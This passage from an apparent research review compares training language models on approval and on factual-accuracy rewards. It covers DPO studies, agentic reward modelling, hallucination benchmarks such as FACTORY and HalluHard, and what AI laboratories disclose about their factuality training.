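Training on both signals gave higher precision than training on approval alone on all three sets, without a lower win rate. It kept a little over half of the precision advantage that training on facts alone had over approval alone. The lead on biographies was 2.6 points, which is just over one standard error with only 183 biographies and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average lead over the three sets was 3.2 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance in the sampling of prompts.

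After training with both signals, precision on biographies was unchanged, but each biography had 13 percent more errors because the answers were longer. Training with approval alone raised the number of errors by 31 percent.

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison from a more accurate starting model, trained to imitate its own earlier answers to factual questions instead of human ones. Approval training lowered its precision on biographies from 49.5 to 46.3 percent. Adding the factual pairs recovered half the loss, bringing precision to 47.9 percent. On the other two sets, training on both signals raised precision above the starting level.

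The study did not vary the weight on approval. The closest it came to changing the balance was a run that created factual pairs for all prompts, including requests for stories and opinions. In that run, precision on biographies rose from 45.0 to 46.8 percent, while the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8 percent. Another run added the two scores with fixed weights before choosing the pairs and produced results close to the main method's.

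One reason to keep the source of the training answers the same in every arm is that an effect of the source could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the reward. Lin and colleagues found such an effect in a pilot experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They used DPO with biographies written with the help of retrieved documents as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. The preferred biographies had a precision of 55.4 percent, far above the model's own, but training on them lowered the model's precision from 35.7 to 23.5 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the model learning to write the kind of detail it could not know. When both answers in each pair came from the model itself and FActScore ranked them, precision rose from 37.9 to 41.6 percent.

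### Agentic reward modelling and its successors

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added separate checks to a general preference model:

reward = λ × preference score + the weighted scores of the checks.

One check covers facts and another covers explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A language model decides which checks to run for each prompt. To save searches, the factual check gathers evidence only about claims on which the two answers differ. On difficult pairs from RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the preference model ArmoRM picked the better answer 34.6 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding the checks, run by GPT-4o mini, raised this to 60.2 percent.

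The researchers then used the rewards to choose pairs of a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers to 20,000 prompts, and trained the model on them with DPO. The model answered 54.8 percent of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly before this training, 51.6 percent after training with the preference score alone, and 55.3 percent after training with the combined reward. The two trained versions scored almost the same on MT-Bench, which measures general quality (6.0 and 6.1 out of 10).

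This fits the idea that a factual signal can prevent a loss, but the comparison has several gaps. The combined reward also included the check on instructions, and no run used the factual signal alone. TriviaQA requires only short answers. Results on TruthfulQA were mixed: the combined reward did better than the preference score with the model's own answers (48.5 against 44.4 percent) but slightly worse with an existing dataset of answers (44.1 against 45.0 percent). Lin and colleagues also used TruthfulQA. Its questions touch on common misconceptions, but it doesn't systematically test what happens when a user asserts one.

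λ is exactly the quantity that the test would raise, and Peng and colleagues fixed it at 1, along with the weights of the checks. They suggest adjusting the weights to the prompt in future work.

More recent studies mostly pair the factual reward with something other than approval. Wang and colleagues use checklists, and the continuous baseline in *Only Say What You Know* uses detail and relevance terms. Meta's relevance term is closer to approval, but Chen and colleagues tried it only at weights of 0 and 0.1. The University of Washington group trained on a quality judge alone and on facts alone, but did not combine the two.

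None of these studies increases the pressure from approval step by step. The closest evidence comes from the original 2023 study, where raising the weight on relevance removed most of the factual gain, even though the factual weight stayed the same. Pressure from approval could have the same effect, or a worse one on prompts where the user is wrong.

### How accurate long answers are now

Long answers still contain many unsupported claims when the questions are difficult. For *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues had people check 100 sentences from each of six leading mid-2025 models, which all received retrieved passages with the question. Most models had a factual precision above 90 percent on LongFact, but about 75 percent on the new set of roughly 10,000 questions and about 60 percent on its 421 hardest. The researchers selected the hardest questions partly because some of the tested models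 did badly on them, so the 60 percent figure is weak evidence about everyday use. The results do show that LongFact has become too easy to distinguish good models.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it, even if the claim was true. The judge read full documents instead of search snippets. On whether a source supported a claim, it agreed with the joint verdicts of two human checkers 87.9 percent of the time, while the checkers agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time.

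The benchmark also shows how much the hallucination rate can differ for reasons unrelated to a dedicated factual reward. These rates are averages over the four subjects:

| Difference | Models compared | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GPT-5-nano → GPT-5 | 85.1% → 71.8% |
| Reasoning before the answer | GPT-5 → GPT-5-thinking | 71.8% → 64.8% |
| Newer version | GPT-5-thinking → GPT-5.2-thinking | 64.8% → 53.8% |
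| Web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Only the search comparisons keep the model the same. The newer version may differ from the older one in its data, its rewards or anything else. Switching on search halved the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a larger change than most of the training experiments produced.

Search mainly helped models find real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but the cited source still did not support 51.6 percent of the claims. On legal questions, the same model did slightly worse with search than without.

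*HalluHard* suggests that the test of approval pressure should include conversations as well as single questions, and real but obscure subjects as well as invented ones. Outside programming, hallucinations became more common in later turns, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. In a separate experiment with short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers but to guess about real, obscure ones, so a test that relies on invented names could make a policy look more careful than it is.

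### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported errors. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

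Choosing prompts by earlier models' failures can also favour a new model. If two models each make an error on 10 percent of prompts, but on different ones, the newer model will look far more accurate on the prompts where the older one failed, even though the two are equally accurate overall. The effect on Astra's lead depends on how many of the reported errors came from Sol.

Fortune (2026) reported another problem with comparing published scores. OpenAI said in a disclaimer on its blog that evaluation scores were "the maximum at any effort". If a model has the same true score at five effort settings and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five measurements will on average be about 2.3 points above the true score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

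Google's figures are for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the model's error rate was 55 percent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that call for search, and 35 percent lower on questions that test knowledge from training. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score, 68.8 percent, on the whole FACTS suite, which includes questions about images. The error rates compare two generations of a model, so they can't separate the effect of a reward from that of scale or data.

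The labs disclose little about their rewards. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said its training combines several signals, including one for correctness. Its Astra card describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to refine their thinking and recognize mistakes, but neither the training section nor the hallucinations section mentions a separate factual reward. *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists reducing hallucinations among the core training objectives for Claude Mythos Preview, but a developer could pursue that objective through a dedicated reward, better data or training the model to abstain.

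The gains from one model to the next are therefore weak evidence that dedicated factual rewards work, even if the laboratories use them. A laboratory could provide much better evidence by training the same model with and without its factual reward and publishing both versions' results with search switched off.
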